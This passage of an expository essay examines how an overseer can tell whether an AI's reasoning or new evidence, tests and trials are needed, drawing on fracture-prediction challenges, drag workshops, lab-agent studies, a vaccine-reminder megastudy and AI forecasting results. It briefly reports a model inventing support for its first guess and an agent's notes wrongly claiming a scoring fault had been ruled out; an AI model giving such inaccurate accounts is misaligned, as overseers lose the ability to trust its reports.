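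Suppose there are 100 unknowns and 60 examples, so α is 0.6. With unlimited training, the error settles at 0.4. An ideal reasoner would do no better, because 60 equations leave 40 percent of the problem undetermined. With only 1,200 noise-free training tasks, τ is 12 and the error settles at 0.44. A better method could remove the extra 0.04, even though the model's error has stopped falling. A plateau therefore shows where one method stops improving, which can be above the lowest error the evidence allows.

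If the model has trained on too few tasks, fewer than about 800 in this example, its correction rule has flaws that repetition amplifies. The error falls at first and then grows with every further step. With more examples than unknowns and enough training, the error falls toward zero. Takanami and Pehlevan found the same general pattern in small neural networks that don't satisfy all the simplifying assumptions. Both the theory and the tests cover only linear problems, where each step is a numerical correction. Work on a proof doesn't necessarily improve gradually in this way.

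### Whether models notice that a fact is missing

An overseer who delegates the thinking wants the AI to stop and tell her which fact it needs. In tests published in 2025, models often failed to do this.

*QuestBench* (2025) gave models reasoning problems with information left out and scored whether they picked the right question to ask. OpenAI's o1-preview picked correctly 98 and 91 percent of the time on two sets of mathematics problems, but only 50 percent in logic and 42 percent in planning. When the researchers told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reason step by step, its score rose from 8 to 34 percent in planning but fell from 95 to 74 percent on one of the mathematics sets.

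*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. Training models to reason made them 24 percent worse, on average, at declining such questions. This happened even in mathematics and science, which developers explicitly train models to reason about. Making models larger helped little.

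Part of the problem is that models don't act on what they notice. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) found that reasoning models wrote two to four times as many tokens when a question lacked a necessary premise. They often noticed the gap early but kept rereading the question and guessing what the user had meant. Models without reasoning training gave short replies that quickly pointed out the missing premise. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models recognize internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to decline the unsolvable ones. In the 2026 experiments by Lee and colleagues, small models also expressed doubt often but rarely made progress as a result.

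*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment on how well people and models choose what evidence to collect. They played a game with four buttons. One button lights up red 90 percent of the time and the others 50 percent. The player presses buttons between 2 and 15 times, with some buttons blocked in each round, and then says which button is different. The best possible strategy succeeds in 67.8 percent of games, and people succeeded in about 61 percent.

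The researchers divided each player's shortfall into two parts by calculating how often the player would have won if it had drawn the best conclusion from the presses it made. The difference between that rate and 67.8 percent comes from poor choices of what to press, and the rest comes from poor conclusions. Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the loss from poor conclusions by 10.9 points but the loss from poor presses by only 3.0. Some models matched or beat people at drawing conclusions, but every model lost more than people did from poor presses.

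An ideal reasoner could calculate which button to press, so this weakness is computation-limited. One model that the researchers examined closely used more reasoning tokens to choose its presses than to reach its final answer. An overseer therefore can't assume that an AI that reasons well from her file will also choose the next test well.

### When a flat curve misleads

Some questions stay unanswered even when the evidence contains the answer. In *Sci∏vot*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 248 decisions from research projects run by AI agents. In each case, a senior researcher had corrected the agent's plan. Each model saw the project's records up to that point and chose between the original plan and the corrected one.

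In one project, a small language model scored zero on several groups of programming tasks because the scoring program never extracted the answers from the model's output. The agent had written in its notes that earlier checks had ruled out a scoring fault, and it planned to try a larger model.

At medium effort, the five models chose the corrected plan 39 percent of the time on average. Thirteen doctoral students and postdocs who were new to the projects and had an AI assistant chose it 73 percent of the time. From the lowest effort setting to the highest, four models improved and one fell from 36 to 29 percent.

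The researchers also had the models review their choices twice, without telling them whether they had been right. In the first review, the models corrected 422 wrong choices and changed 302 right ones to wrong ones. In the second, they corrected 264 and made 305 wrong. Average accuracy rose from 39 to 44 percent after the first review, then fell to 42 percent after the second. In the programming case, Opus 5 chose the larger model, then questioned the scoring and switched to the corrected plan, but later switched back on a premise contradicted by the code it had been given. The percentages don't show how common such mistakes are in research, because Sun and colleagues selected cases on which models' answers varied. But people scored higher, which suggests that the records often contained enough information to choose well.

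A curve can also be flat because a reasoner keeps refining a bad approach. In *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 1,338 attempts by AI agents to train a language model. The agents changed their basic strategy between training runs only 2.1 percent of the time. In further experiments on hard mathematics problems, about 14 million additional tokens produced only one more correct answer. When a person told the agent partway through to switch strategies, the final score was up to 17.44 points higher than when the agent continued by itself with the same remaining time. Advice from another AI wasn't enough to make the agent switch. It adopted all 22 of the small adjustments that the other AI suggested, but none of the 21 new strategies.

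With a proof, there may be no visible progress until the day someone finds it. How much a long failure reveals depends on how quickly success would have come if it were possible. Suppose an overseer gives even odds that her file contains the answer, and that if it does, each hour of work has a 1 percent chance of finding it. After 100 hours without success, the probability that the file contains the answer is

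0.5 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ / (0.5 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ + 0.5) ≈ 27 percent

If a question starts with a 50 percent probability of being solvable by thinking, and each hour of thinking has a 0.1 percent chance of solving it if it is solvable, then 100 hours of failure lower that probability only to 48 percent. Mathematicians had failed to solve the Navier–Stokes problem for a century when OpenAI claimed a solution.

### Disagreement and growing confidence

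Ideal reasoners with the same prior and the same file would agree, whatever facts are missing. So when careful people still disagree after long thought, missing facts alone don't explain the disagreement. If one overseer stays at 70 percent on the bracket and another at 40, then unless their priors differ, at least one of them is 15 or more points away from the figure the file supports. They may have more thinking to do, whether or not a fact is also missing.

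This reasoning requires people and AI models to state probabilities rather than yes-or-no verdicts. Two people who both put the probability at 70 percent can give opposite verdicts because one of them is more worried about a collapse. An AI model that is 70 percent sure may say yes in seven of ten attempts and no in the other three, which looks like disagreement but may accurately reflect its uncertainty.

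Agreement can be just as misleading when the judges share an error. In the study by Sun and colleagues, all five models chose the wrong plan on 49 cases, whichever plan they saw first, and all chose the right one on 16. On this deliberately difficult set, a unanimous panel was therefore wrong three times out of four. The models had all read the same records, which included the original agents' mistaken explanations. Without the records, their average accuracy rose from 39 to 56 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

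An overseer should expect to grow more confident as she works through a correct proof. Her confidence about the bracket, however, should settle near 70 percent. If it climbs to 95 percent without any new observation, she may have found something important in the file, or she may have invented support for her first guess, as gpt-oss-20b did. To check, she can write down what changed her mind and ask someone else to find it in the file. She can also look at how often she was right about earlier brackets when she felt 95 percent sure.

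Like Lee and colleagues, she can also vary the evidence. She asks her assistants to suppose first that a microscope has shown the bracket's grain to be sound, and then that it has shown a flaw. If their estimate has stayed at 70 percent through several rounds of rethinking but moves to 90 on the first supposition and 10 on the second, the microscope is probably a better use of her time than another round. As a control, she can have them suppose something irrelevant, such as a different color of paint, which shouldn't move the estimate. The assistants might still have overlooked a line in the file that would let them work out the state of the grain, so she should have someone look for one before she pays for the test.

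## Engineering design: what calculation settles and what needs a test

An AI submits the final design of a bracket, and its overseer has to decide whether the design is good. She can break that question into smaller ones and sort them by what would answer each. The bracket is a flat metal arm, 40 millimeters wide and 6 millimeters thick, attached to a wall. It is specified to carry 300 newtons, about the weight of 30 kilograms, 200 millimeters from the wall.

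| Question | What answers it | Limited by |
|---|---|---|
| How high is the stress under the specified load? | Calculation | Computation |
| At what stress does the alloy bend permanently? | Published data sheet | Information that someone has recorded |
| How many loadings do brackets survive, and how much do they differ? | Fatigue tests | Information that an experiment can produce |
| What will people hang on it? | Observation of brackets in use | Information that partly lies in the future |

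The calculation takes a minute. The greatest bending stress in such an arm is

stress = 6 × force × distance / (width × thickness²) = 6 × 300 × 200 / (40 × 6²) = 250 megapascals

An engineer is designing a bracket from an alloy that, according to its data sheet, bends permanently only above 400 megapascals. If she calculates that the load will produce a lower stress than that, the bracket will hold its load on the first day. If she calculates a stress of 450, she can reject the design without testing anything.

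It is harder to predict whether the bracket will last ten years. Repeated loading can crack a metal at stresses far below the stress that would bend it, and seemingly identical parts can survive for very different times. Suppose the alloy's life falls with the fifth power of the stress. A 10 percent error in the stress then changes the predicted life by a factor of 1.1⁵, or about 1.6. Suppose also that a typical bracket's life differs from the average by a factor of 3.2 in either direction. If the two errors are independent, the squares of their logarithms add, and a prediction for a single bracket is typically off by a factor of 3.5. A perfect stress calculation would reduce that only to 3.2. Tests can't reduce the scatter between brackets, but they can show her how large it is and what the average life is. She needs both to choose a safe thickness.

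If ten years of use means ten million loadings, a machine that applies ten per second can test a bracket in about 12 days. If 29 randomly chosen brackets all pass, the engineer can be 95 percent confident that at least 90 percent of all such brackets would pass. If only 90 percent would pass, 29 passes in a row would happen less than 5 percent of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047).

This result applies to a load of 300 newtons in dry air. If tenants hang 20 percent more weight on the bracket, its life falls by a factor of 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. She has to observe real tenants to learn how often they do this. Damp air also corrodes metal over the years, which a 12-day test can't reproduce.

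### Verification and validation

Engineers who use computer models similarly distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking whether a program solves its equations correctly, while validation means checking whether those equations describe the real object well enough for the purpose.

Most parts are too complicated for a one-line formula, so a program divides them into small elements and calculates an approximate stress in each. With many programs, halving the size of the elements cuts the error to a quarter. Suppose a coarse model of the bracket gives 230 megapascals and a model with elements half the size gives 245. The change of 15 is three quarters of the original error, so the original error was 20 and the exact answer is 250. An engineer can do all of this by calculation alone, but to validate the model she has to glue strain gauges to a real bracket, load it,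 and compare the readings with the program's output.

Verification therefore deals mostly with computation-limited questions, and validation mostly with information-limited ones. Running the finer model resembles an experiment, but it counts as computation, as with the simulations discussed earlier.

Thinking alone can sometimes show that the equations are wrong. Suppose a program assumes that the metal always springs back, but calculates a stress of 450 megapascals in an alloy that bends permanently at 400. The result contradicts the assumption. Comparing a model with test results already on file also counts as thinking.

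A model can also pass both checks and still give a wrong answer if its inputs are wrong. A correct program with correct equations will calculate the wrong stress if it assumes a load of 300 newtons and tenants hang 360.

Engineers can't calculate an alloy's fracture properties, such as fatigue strength, from basic physics, so they measure them. An ideal reasoner who knew the laws of physics could calculate much more than engineers can, but would still need to know the grains and flaws in the particular piece of metal. So part of what engineers learn from a fatigue test could in principle be calculated from what they already know, though nobody can carry out the calculation.

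### Predicting where metal will break

Researchers can find out how far to trust calculation by committing to a prediction before anyone runs the test. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center, has organized three such exercises, which Kramer, Boyce and colleagues describe in *The Sandia Fracture Challenge*. Each time, the organizers designed an unfamiliar metal part, gave volunteer teams test data on the metal, and asked them to predict when and where the part would crack. Several laboratories then pulled copies of the part until the copies broke.

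| | 2012 | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part | Steel plate with a notch and three holes | Titanium sheet with two notches and three holes, pulled slowly and quickly | 3D-printed steel bar with internal cavities |
| Predictions | 13 | 14 | 21 |
| Main data | Tension and crack-growth tests, drawings | Tension and shear tests, measured dimensions | Plain and notched tension tests, X-ray scans |
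| Crack path | All teams predicted one of the two observed paths | 10 teams predicted the usual path at both speeds | All predictions correct |

In 2012, the crack took one path in 12 of the 16 plates and a different path in the other 4, although all the plates were made from the same drawing. The main suspected cause was the spacing between the notch and the holes, which deviated from the drawing by a few percent in the plates that took the more common path, but by less than 2 percent in the others. The teams had only the drawing, which was the same for both outcomes, as in Mahran's lemma. They therefore could not have calculated from it which path a given plate would take, though measuring the plates could have helped.

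Nearly all the teams predicted the force at the first crack to within the scatter of the measurements. Few correctly predicted how far the notch would have opened by then, and only one correctly predicted the opening at the second crack. The force was easier to predict because it hardly changes just before the first crack.

For the 2014 challenge, the organizers supplied the actual dimensions and added shear tests, which several of the earlier teams had wanted. Seven of the 14 teams came within 10 percent of the measured range on every measure of how the sheet deformed before cracking. But of the teams' 84 predictions of three quantities at two speeds, only 17 fell inside the measured range itself. The teams gave uncertainty ranges for 69 of the predictions, and at least 36 of those ranges didn't overlap the measurements.

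More careful thinking could have prevented some of these errors. The sheet hung from pins that let its ends rotate, but several teams modeled the ends as unable to rotate, which made the modeled sheet too stiff. Another team reported the force at a single point on the edge of its model instead of adding up the forces at all the points.

The teams' models ranged from about 30,000 unknowns to 2.5 million, and the larger ones, which needed more computing power, showed no clear tendency to be more accurate. One of the most successful teams used only 90,000 unknowns. A finer model calculates the consequences of the team's assumptions more precisely, but it can't correct a wrong assumption about the pins or supply a property of titanium that nobody has measured.

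In the 2016 results, prediction became harder as the bar stretched. When it had stretched by a quarter of a millimeter, the average measured force was 7.9 kilonewtons, and 19 of the 21 predictions were within 10 percent of it. At one millimeter, with damage spreading through the metal, the measured force was 6.5 kilonewtons and the predictions ranged from about 0 to 9 kilonewtons. Two teams' predictions stayed within the measured range throughout.

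*The third Sandia fracture challenge* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2019) suggests that the teams did better than in earlier rounds because their models had matured and they had adopted practices that worked before. The organizers had credited the improvement in 2014 to experience and additional data. The part, the metal and the data all changed between rounds, so we can't tell from the results how much of the improvement came from each. The third round's part may also have been easier to predict in one respect, because its large holes mostly determined where it would crack.

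### Predicting the drag of an aircraft

Aircraft engineers run a similar series of workshops on drag, the force with which air resists an aircraft's motion. *Summary of Data from the First AIAA CFD Drag Prediction Workshop* describes the first one as an impartial forum for assessing how well computer programs predict such forces. Eighteen participants submitted 38 solutions for the same wing and body, using 13 programs. Results from three wind tunnels were already public, so this wasn't a blind test like Sandia's.

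Even so, the predictions of drag at a fixed lift spanned 270 drag counts. One count is a drag coefficient of 0.0001, and the total for such a shape is about 300 counts. At the second workshop, in 2003, participants calculated how much drag the engines add. One group's results for the target lift were 11 to 16 counts higher than the wind-tunnel value.

By the fifth workshop, three widely used programs gave closely grouped values at the design condition as their users refined the calculations, according to *CFL3D, FUN3d, and NSU3D Contributions to the Fifth Drag Prediction Workshop*. That agreement is good evidence that the programs solve their equations accurately (verification), but weaker evidence that the equations describe the real flow (validation), because programs that share an inaccurate description of turbulence can agree with one another and all differ from the wind tunnel. Three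 programs might also agree more closely than 13 would have.

Later rounds have added harder physics. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics scheduled the eighth workshop for June 2026, together with one on aeroelasticity, the study of how an aircraft bends in the airflow.

### AI systems that see laboratory results

If an AI can order a test and read the result, its overseer no longer has to choose between an untested plan and a finished product. In 2025, a system called Robin proposed drugs for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Scientists tested the drugs on cells, and Robin used the results to choose more drugs and a follow-up experiment. *LabEvolver* (2026) describes an agent that revises its plan during a laboratory procedure and stores lessons for the next one. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) reports a case in which biological measurements changed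 a system's later decisions.

These systems work within limits that people set. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that ChemCrow, an earlier system that connected a language model to 18 chemistry tools, carried out selected syntheses under a workflow that experts had designed. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a laboratory test shows whether something happened, but doesn't test the AI's explanation of why. Even if a drug makes cells behave as Robin predicted, Robin's account of the mechanism could still be wrong.

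A successful series of experiments also doesn't show that the AI learned from the measurements, because it may have chosen well using what it already knew. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested this with data from completed experiments in which biologists had switched off more than 18,000 genes, one at a time. In each of five rounds, an AI agent chose 128 genes and then saw their recorded results. In a second condition, the researchers shuffled the results among the genes, so the feedback looked normal but meant nothing.

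In one dataset, the agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 59 relevant genes when it was given the true results and 58 when it was given shuffled ones, compared with about 23 for random choice. Across all five datasets, it found 265 with true results and 270 with shuffled ones. Its advantage over chance therefore came from stored knowledge, and the measurements did not help it.

The measurements did contain useful information. When the agent ran on a small Llama model, it found 39 relevant genes in the same dataset, while a standard statistical method that used the true results found 148. The statistical method also had the model's numerical representations of the genes, so it could draw on some of the same knowledge. On another dataset, however, the statistical method found only 23 genes, while the agent found 44.

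Newer systems can make better use of feedback, at least after special training. Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026), in *Biology-in-the-loop*, trained a model called AssayFormer on 1,349 completed gene screens, partly by rewarding it for relevant genes that it found only because it had seen earlier results. In one screen, when the model chose the next 100 genes after the first 300, it found 11 relevant genes with the earlier results and 7 without them. The model and its stored knowledge were the same both times, so the four additional genes came from the measurements.

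In their full system, a language model chooses genes for the first three rounds, when general knowledge matters most, and AssayFormer chooses them after that. On 20 later screens, the system found 5.67 times as many relevant genes as random choice would have. Edwards and colleagues say that studies still conflict on whether general language models reliably learn from experimental feedback.

Other comparisons are harder to interpret. *FGSS-BO* (2026) shuffled the results that an AI used to revise its hypotheses and found no clear difference in performance, but the statistical model that helped choose the experiments still had the true results. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) found that language models generally did better with feedback on earlier attempts than with more reasoning effort. Some of that feedback was the models' own criticism or the output of code they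 had run, which counts as deliberation here.

To separate the benefit of better reasoning from that of new measurements, researchers would need to compare a weaker and a stronger reasoner, each with and without true results, on the same number of experiments. No published study appears to have done this in a working laboratory. The gene studies come closest, but they replay old data and so leave out failed procedures, contaminated samples and faulty instruments.

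### What an overseer can rate before a test

Until someone has loaded a bracket repeatedly, the overseer can fairly rate the AI on its analysis but not on whether its bracket will last. She can redo the stress calculation by hand, ask for a run with smaller elements, and check the program's assumptions about the screws that hold the bracket to the wall. A second, independent team may catch mistakes like the missing forces in the 2014 challenge. The organizers of that challenge later recommended at least two independent teams when lives depend on a prediction. The overseer should also make sure that the AI labels simulated results as predictions. *Discovery Foundation Models* describes a system that never counts a simulated result as a measurement.

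She can also rate the AI's choice of test before anyone runs it. A good test examines the most likely way for the bracket to fail and has at least one plausible result that would change her decision. Pulling one bracket until it snaps would be a poor choice, because it measures strength, which the data sheet already covers, and shows nothing about fatigue. She can also withhold some evidence from the AI. In *OPERA* (2026), AI agents adjust optical experiments using detailed measurements, but the researchers judge success against a reference that the agents never see.

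The AI should also state how uncertain it is. In the 2016 challenge, teams could give a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile of the force they expected. One standard way to score such a range is

score = width of the range + 5 × distance by which the result falls outside it

A lower score is better, and forecasters do best by stating their honest percentiles. The table shows how three teams' ranges for the force at one millimeter score against the measured average of 6.54 kilonewtons.

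| Predicted range (kilonewtons) | Width | Distance outside | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.74 to 7.76 | 0.02 | 1.20 | 6.0 |
| 1.76 to 6.99 | 5.23 | 0 | 5.2 |
| 6.86 to 7.74 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 2.5 |

The narrowest range scores worst because it is precise but wrong. The widest range contains the result but is too wide to help a designer much. The third range scores best, even though it just misses the result.

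The overseer can't score the AI's range for a new bracket until someone tests the bracket. But she can score the ranges it gave for earlier brackets that people have since tested, and use that record to decide how much to rely on the new range. The record is a good guide only if the earlier brackets resemble the new one.

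## Policy and forecasting: what argument settles and what needs a trial

Suppose an AI advises a city health service to text its patients reminders to get a vaccine booster, and the overseer has to approve or reject the plan. The service has 500,000 patients, about 5 percent of whom would get the booster within a month without a reminder. Sending everyone two texts costs $20,000.

She can settle many questions at her desk. She can check the plan for contradictions, such as a step that requires replies from patients whose phone numbers the service doesn't have. A lawyer can check the plan against the rules on texting patients. She can also calculate how large an effect the plan needs. If the service will pay up to $20 for each additional vaccination, the texts have to produce 1,000 of them, which means raising the share of patients vaccinated by 0.2 percentage points. A trial can't answer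 whether a health service should press people about vaccines at all, because that is a question of values.

Nothing in the file determines how many of these patients will respond. The overseer can only estimate the number from what happened elsewhere.

### Reminders and free rides

The best evidence comes from a megastudy, an experiment that tests many interventions at once on the same population (Milkman, Ellis and colleagues, 2024, *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*). In November 2022, the researchers randomly assigned each of 3.66 million customers of CVS Pharmacy, an American chain, to receive no message or one of eight sets of texts. One set also offered a free Lyft ride to the pharmacy and back.

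Among people who received no message, 5.09 percent got the booster at CVS within 30 days. The texts raised that by an average of 1.05 percentage points, and every set raised it by between 0.95 and 1.20 points. The same increase in the overseer's city would mean 5,250 additional vaccinations at $3.81 each. The texts would still be worth sending even if the effect were a fifth as large. *A guide to megastudies* describes an earlier megastudy that tested 22 different texts about flu shots on Walmart customers, and all of them did better than no message. So the overseer can reasonably approve the plan without a trial of her own, even though she can't say how many people will respond. She would have less reason for confidence if most of her patients had never had a COVID vaccine, because everyone in the CVS experiment had already had one.

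Adding a free ride to the reminder did not measurably increase vaccination. The plain reminder raised the vaccination rate by 1.01 percentage points, and the reminder with a ride raised it by 0.97. Given the sizes of the groups, the ride itself probably changed the rate by between −0.3 and +0.2 points. The White House had backed a similar program in 2021, but nobody evaluated it.

Milkman and colleagues then showed the messages to 199 laypeople and 163 behavioral scientists with PhDs, told them the vaccination rate without messages, and asked them to predict the results.

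| | Laypeople | Behavioral scientists | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase from reminders alone (points) | 12.2 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Increase from reminder and free ride (points) | 20.1 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| Correlation between predicted and actual effects | −0.01 | 0.24 | |

Better reasoning could have corrected part of this error. Earlier trials had measured increases of up to 4 percentage points, but in groups where more than a tenth of people got vaccinated without a reminder. A rise from 20 to 24 percent, for instance, is an increase of a fifth. The forecasters had been told that the rate without messages was 5.31 percent, and a fifth of that is 1.06 points, almost exactly the actual increase. Milkman and colleagues also suspect that forecasters overlooked the low starting rate. But the earlier trials did not establish that effects would scale in proportion to the starting rate, so even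 a careful forecaster would have needed to give a wide range.

The evidence on free rides was mixed. People who lived farther from a vaccination site were less likely to get vaccinated, and small obstacles often stop people from doing what they intend to do. But cash payments, which people could have spent on a ride, had produced no measurable increase in COVID vaccination in the United States. An ideal reasoner might have concluded that free rides probably wouldn't help, but would still have needed the experiment to rule out a benefit.

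Choosing the best text message takes far more data than deciding whether to send one. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 8,300 people in each group to detect an increase from 5 to 6 percent. To detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points between two messages, it needs about 900,000 in each group, which is more patients than the city has. The overseer can pick any of the tested messages without knowing which is best.

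### How good the forecasts usually are

Behavioral scientists have forecast other results more accurately. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academic experts and others to predict how hard people would work at a task under 15 schemes of payment and encouragement. The experts' average forecast came close to the results and was more accurate than 96 percent of the individual forecasts. An expert's rank, citations and field made no difference to accuracy. Experts as a group were more accurate than nonexperts, except at ranking the schemes from best to worst.

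*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyzed 53,298 forecasts of 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast predicted the results well but overestimated the effects. Expertise in the field didn't make forecasters more accurate, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. An overseer with several advisers would therefore do better to average their estimates than to follow the one who sounds most confident. But averaging doesn't remove an error the advisers share, and optimism about interventions seems to be one. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics, practitioners and laypeople all overestimated how much a set of messages would encourage people to wear masks.

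Software companies have used A/B tests to check their own predictions on a much larger scale. Microsoft's *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (2013) reports that fewer than a third of the ideas the company tested improved the measure they were meant to improve, and that the share was even lower at Bing, its search engine. Slides by Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016) add that about a third made no clear difference and another third made things worse.

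Suppose a company has 30 ideas, of which ten raise revenue by $1 million each, ten do nothing and ten lower it by $1 million each. The company gains nothing if it launches all of them, but $10 million if it tests them first and launches only the winners. Its engineers had thought about each idea and expected it to work, so deliberation hadn't told them which ten would.

Low success rates don't show that their deliberation was useless. The ideas that nobody built may have been much worse, and Bing's engineers had already made most of the obvious improvements. But deliberation can also lead people to discard good ideas. *Getting the Most Out of A/B and Other Controlled Tests* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) describes a new way to display ad headlines on Bing that would have taken an engineer a few days to build. Managers gave it low priority in 2012. When an engineer eventually tested it, revenue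 rose by 12 percent.

### Language models that predict trials

If an AI could accurately predict the results of trials, an overseer would need fewer of them. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 measured effects. They had GPT-4 simulate how various Americans would respond to each version of a survey, then compared the simulated answers across versions to predict each effect. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. In an earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85. It stayed high for experiments unpublished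 at the model's training cutoff, so the model wasn't just remembering results.

The model overestimated the effects, as people do. This matters a great deal to an overseer who needs an effect of at least 0.2 points to cover her costs, though it matters little to someone choosing which of two messages to try. On 606 effects from 15 megastudies, the model's correlations were lower, but comparable to those of pooled experts.

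*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78 percent accuracy on 276 experiments from the economics literature, but much weaker results on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms. The 78 percent figure is hard to interpret because a model may have read about many of these experiments in training.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, was more careful about this and used studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. The models read each study's published plan, without internet access, and predicted its effects. Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the outcome normally varies from person to person. On 862 questions from 21 papers, half of GPT-6 Astra's predictions were within 0.053 standard deviations of the result.

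That is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the effects were small. Predicting zero every time would have given a mean squared error of 0.040, compared with 0.021 for Astra, so Astra removed a little under half of the error.

Some of the remaining error was impossible to remove. By luck, one group in a trial may contain more people who would have done well anyway, which shifts the measured effect in a way that can't be predicted from the trial's plan. Published standard errors show how large such shifts typically are, so Vivalt could subtract their contribution to the error. On the 538 questions with usable standard errors, Astra's squared error was 0.0236, of which 0.0091 was sampling noise. The other 0.0145 still includes error from both poor reasoning and missing facts about the people in each study. Always predicting zero would have left 0.0383.

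More thinking made little difference. When Vivalt lowered the models' reasoning effort by one setting and halved the limit on their output, squared error changed by between −3.5 and +9.1 percent. Astra's rose by 2.6 percent, which could be chance. Even the lower setting allowed plenty of thinking, so this doesn't show how the models would do with none. Astra's error was 29 percent lower than the older GPT-5.1's on the same questions, but Astra both reasons better and knows about more recent events.

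The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also useful. For five of the six models tested, about 80 percent of results fell inside the models' 80 percent ranges, and wider ranges went with larger errors. Vivalt suggests running trials where an AI's range is wide and the answer could change a policy, which amounts to using forecasts to estimate the value of information. However, the sample may make the models look better than they are, because it contains only effects that researchers reported and that matched their plans closely, and well-documented studies may be easier to predict. Vivalt also can't fully rule out that some results leaked into the training data, although the models still beat simple benchmarks after she removed up to half of the papers, starting with those they had predicted best.

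### Why some lives are hard to predict

Vivalt could measure part of the floor because trials publish their sampling error. Usually nobody knows how much of a prediction's error comes from missing facts. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose organizers published the results in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for more than 4,000 American families when the child was fifteen, including the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had thousands of pieces of information on each family, which researchers had gathered from the child's birth until age nine.

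The best entries explained about 20 percent of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and only about 5 percent of it in the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well.

A team's squared error is again the sum of a floor, which statisticians call irreducible error, and a gap, or learning error. The competition measured only the total. If the best entry explained 20 percent of the variation in grades, irreducible error accounts for at most 80 percent of the variation, and possibly much less.

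The similar scores of so many teams suggest, but don't prove, that the teams were close to the floor. They all learned from the same few thousand families, which may be too few to reveal a complicated pattern among thousands of variables. A hundred more teams using the same data would have had the same difficulty.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went back and interviewed 40 of the families at length. An interview can show what kind of error made a prediction wrong. Suppose a teenager's grades were far better than predicted because a neighbor started helping with homework after the last survey. No model could have found that in the data, so the error was irreducible. But if the neighbor was already helping when the child was nine and a survey answer mentioned it, a better model might have used that answer.

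People interviewed after an event can find a reason for almost anything that happened, and 40 families are too few to estimate what share of the error is irreducible. The interviews can still show what a longer survey should ask about. An overseer who wants to know why an AI's forecasts failed could similarly take the worst misses and check whether anything in the file had pointed to the real outcome.

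### Forecasting world events

Forecasting elections, wars and prices continually tests how much careful thought can predict, because the outcomes become known within months and nobody can look them up beforehand. In 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued that AI would not forecast geopolitical events meaningfully better than trained people. They reasoned that some error is irreducible, so if skilled forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can know, a more capable reasoner could improve on them only slightly.

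At first, AI systems scored well behind superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. ForecastBench, a continuing test, compares the two using the Brier score, which is the squared error of a probability forecast, so lower is better. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that in October 2025 the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081.

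By July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute, which runs ForecastBench, last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this two-year-old baseline. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its objection is sound, and the institute acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable over time.

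On September 5, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth in the seasonal forecasting contest, which had hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of crude oil and whether an outbreak of hantavirus would spread. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

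None of this refutes Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted only that AI wouldn't clearly pull ahead, which leaves room for it to catch up. The people who enter the Cup aren't necessarily the best in the world, and luck affects any single contest. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of studies by Metaculus, the platform that runs the Cup, reports that a team of professionals scored higher than a team of the best bots in four quarterly contests between 2024 and 2025, although one of the four margins could have been chance. Those contests took place over a year ago.

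Prediction markets, where people bet on events, offer some evidence that forecasting accuracy has a ceiling. On many ForecastBench questions, forecasters are given the current market price, which serves as a probability. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, examined all 527 forecasters on the test as of August 2026 and found none that reliably beat that price. The leading AI system and the superforecasters' median came closest. If neither people nor machines can improve on the price, it may already reflect most of what anyone can know about the event.

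Some traders claim to beat it. One AI developer turned $35 into $1.94 million on a prediction market in seven months. But that was the sixth-best return in the market's history, and among so many traders a few will do extremely well by luck.

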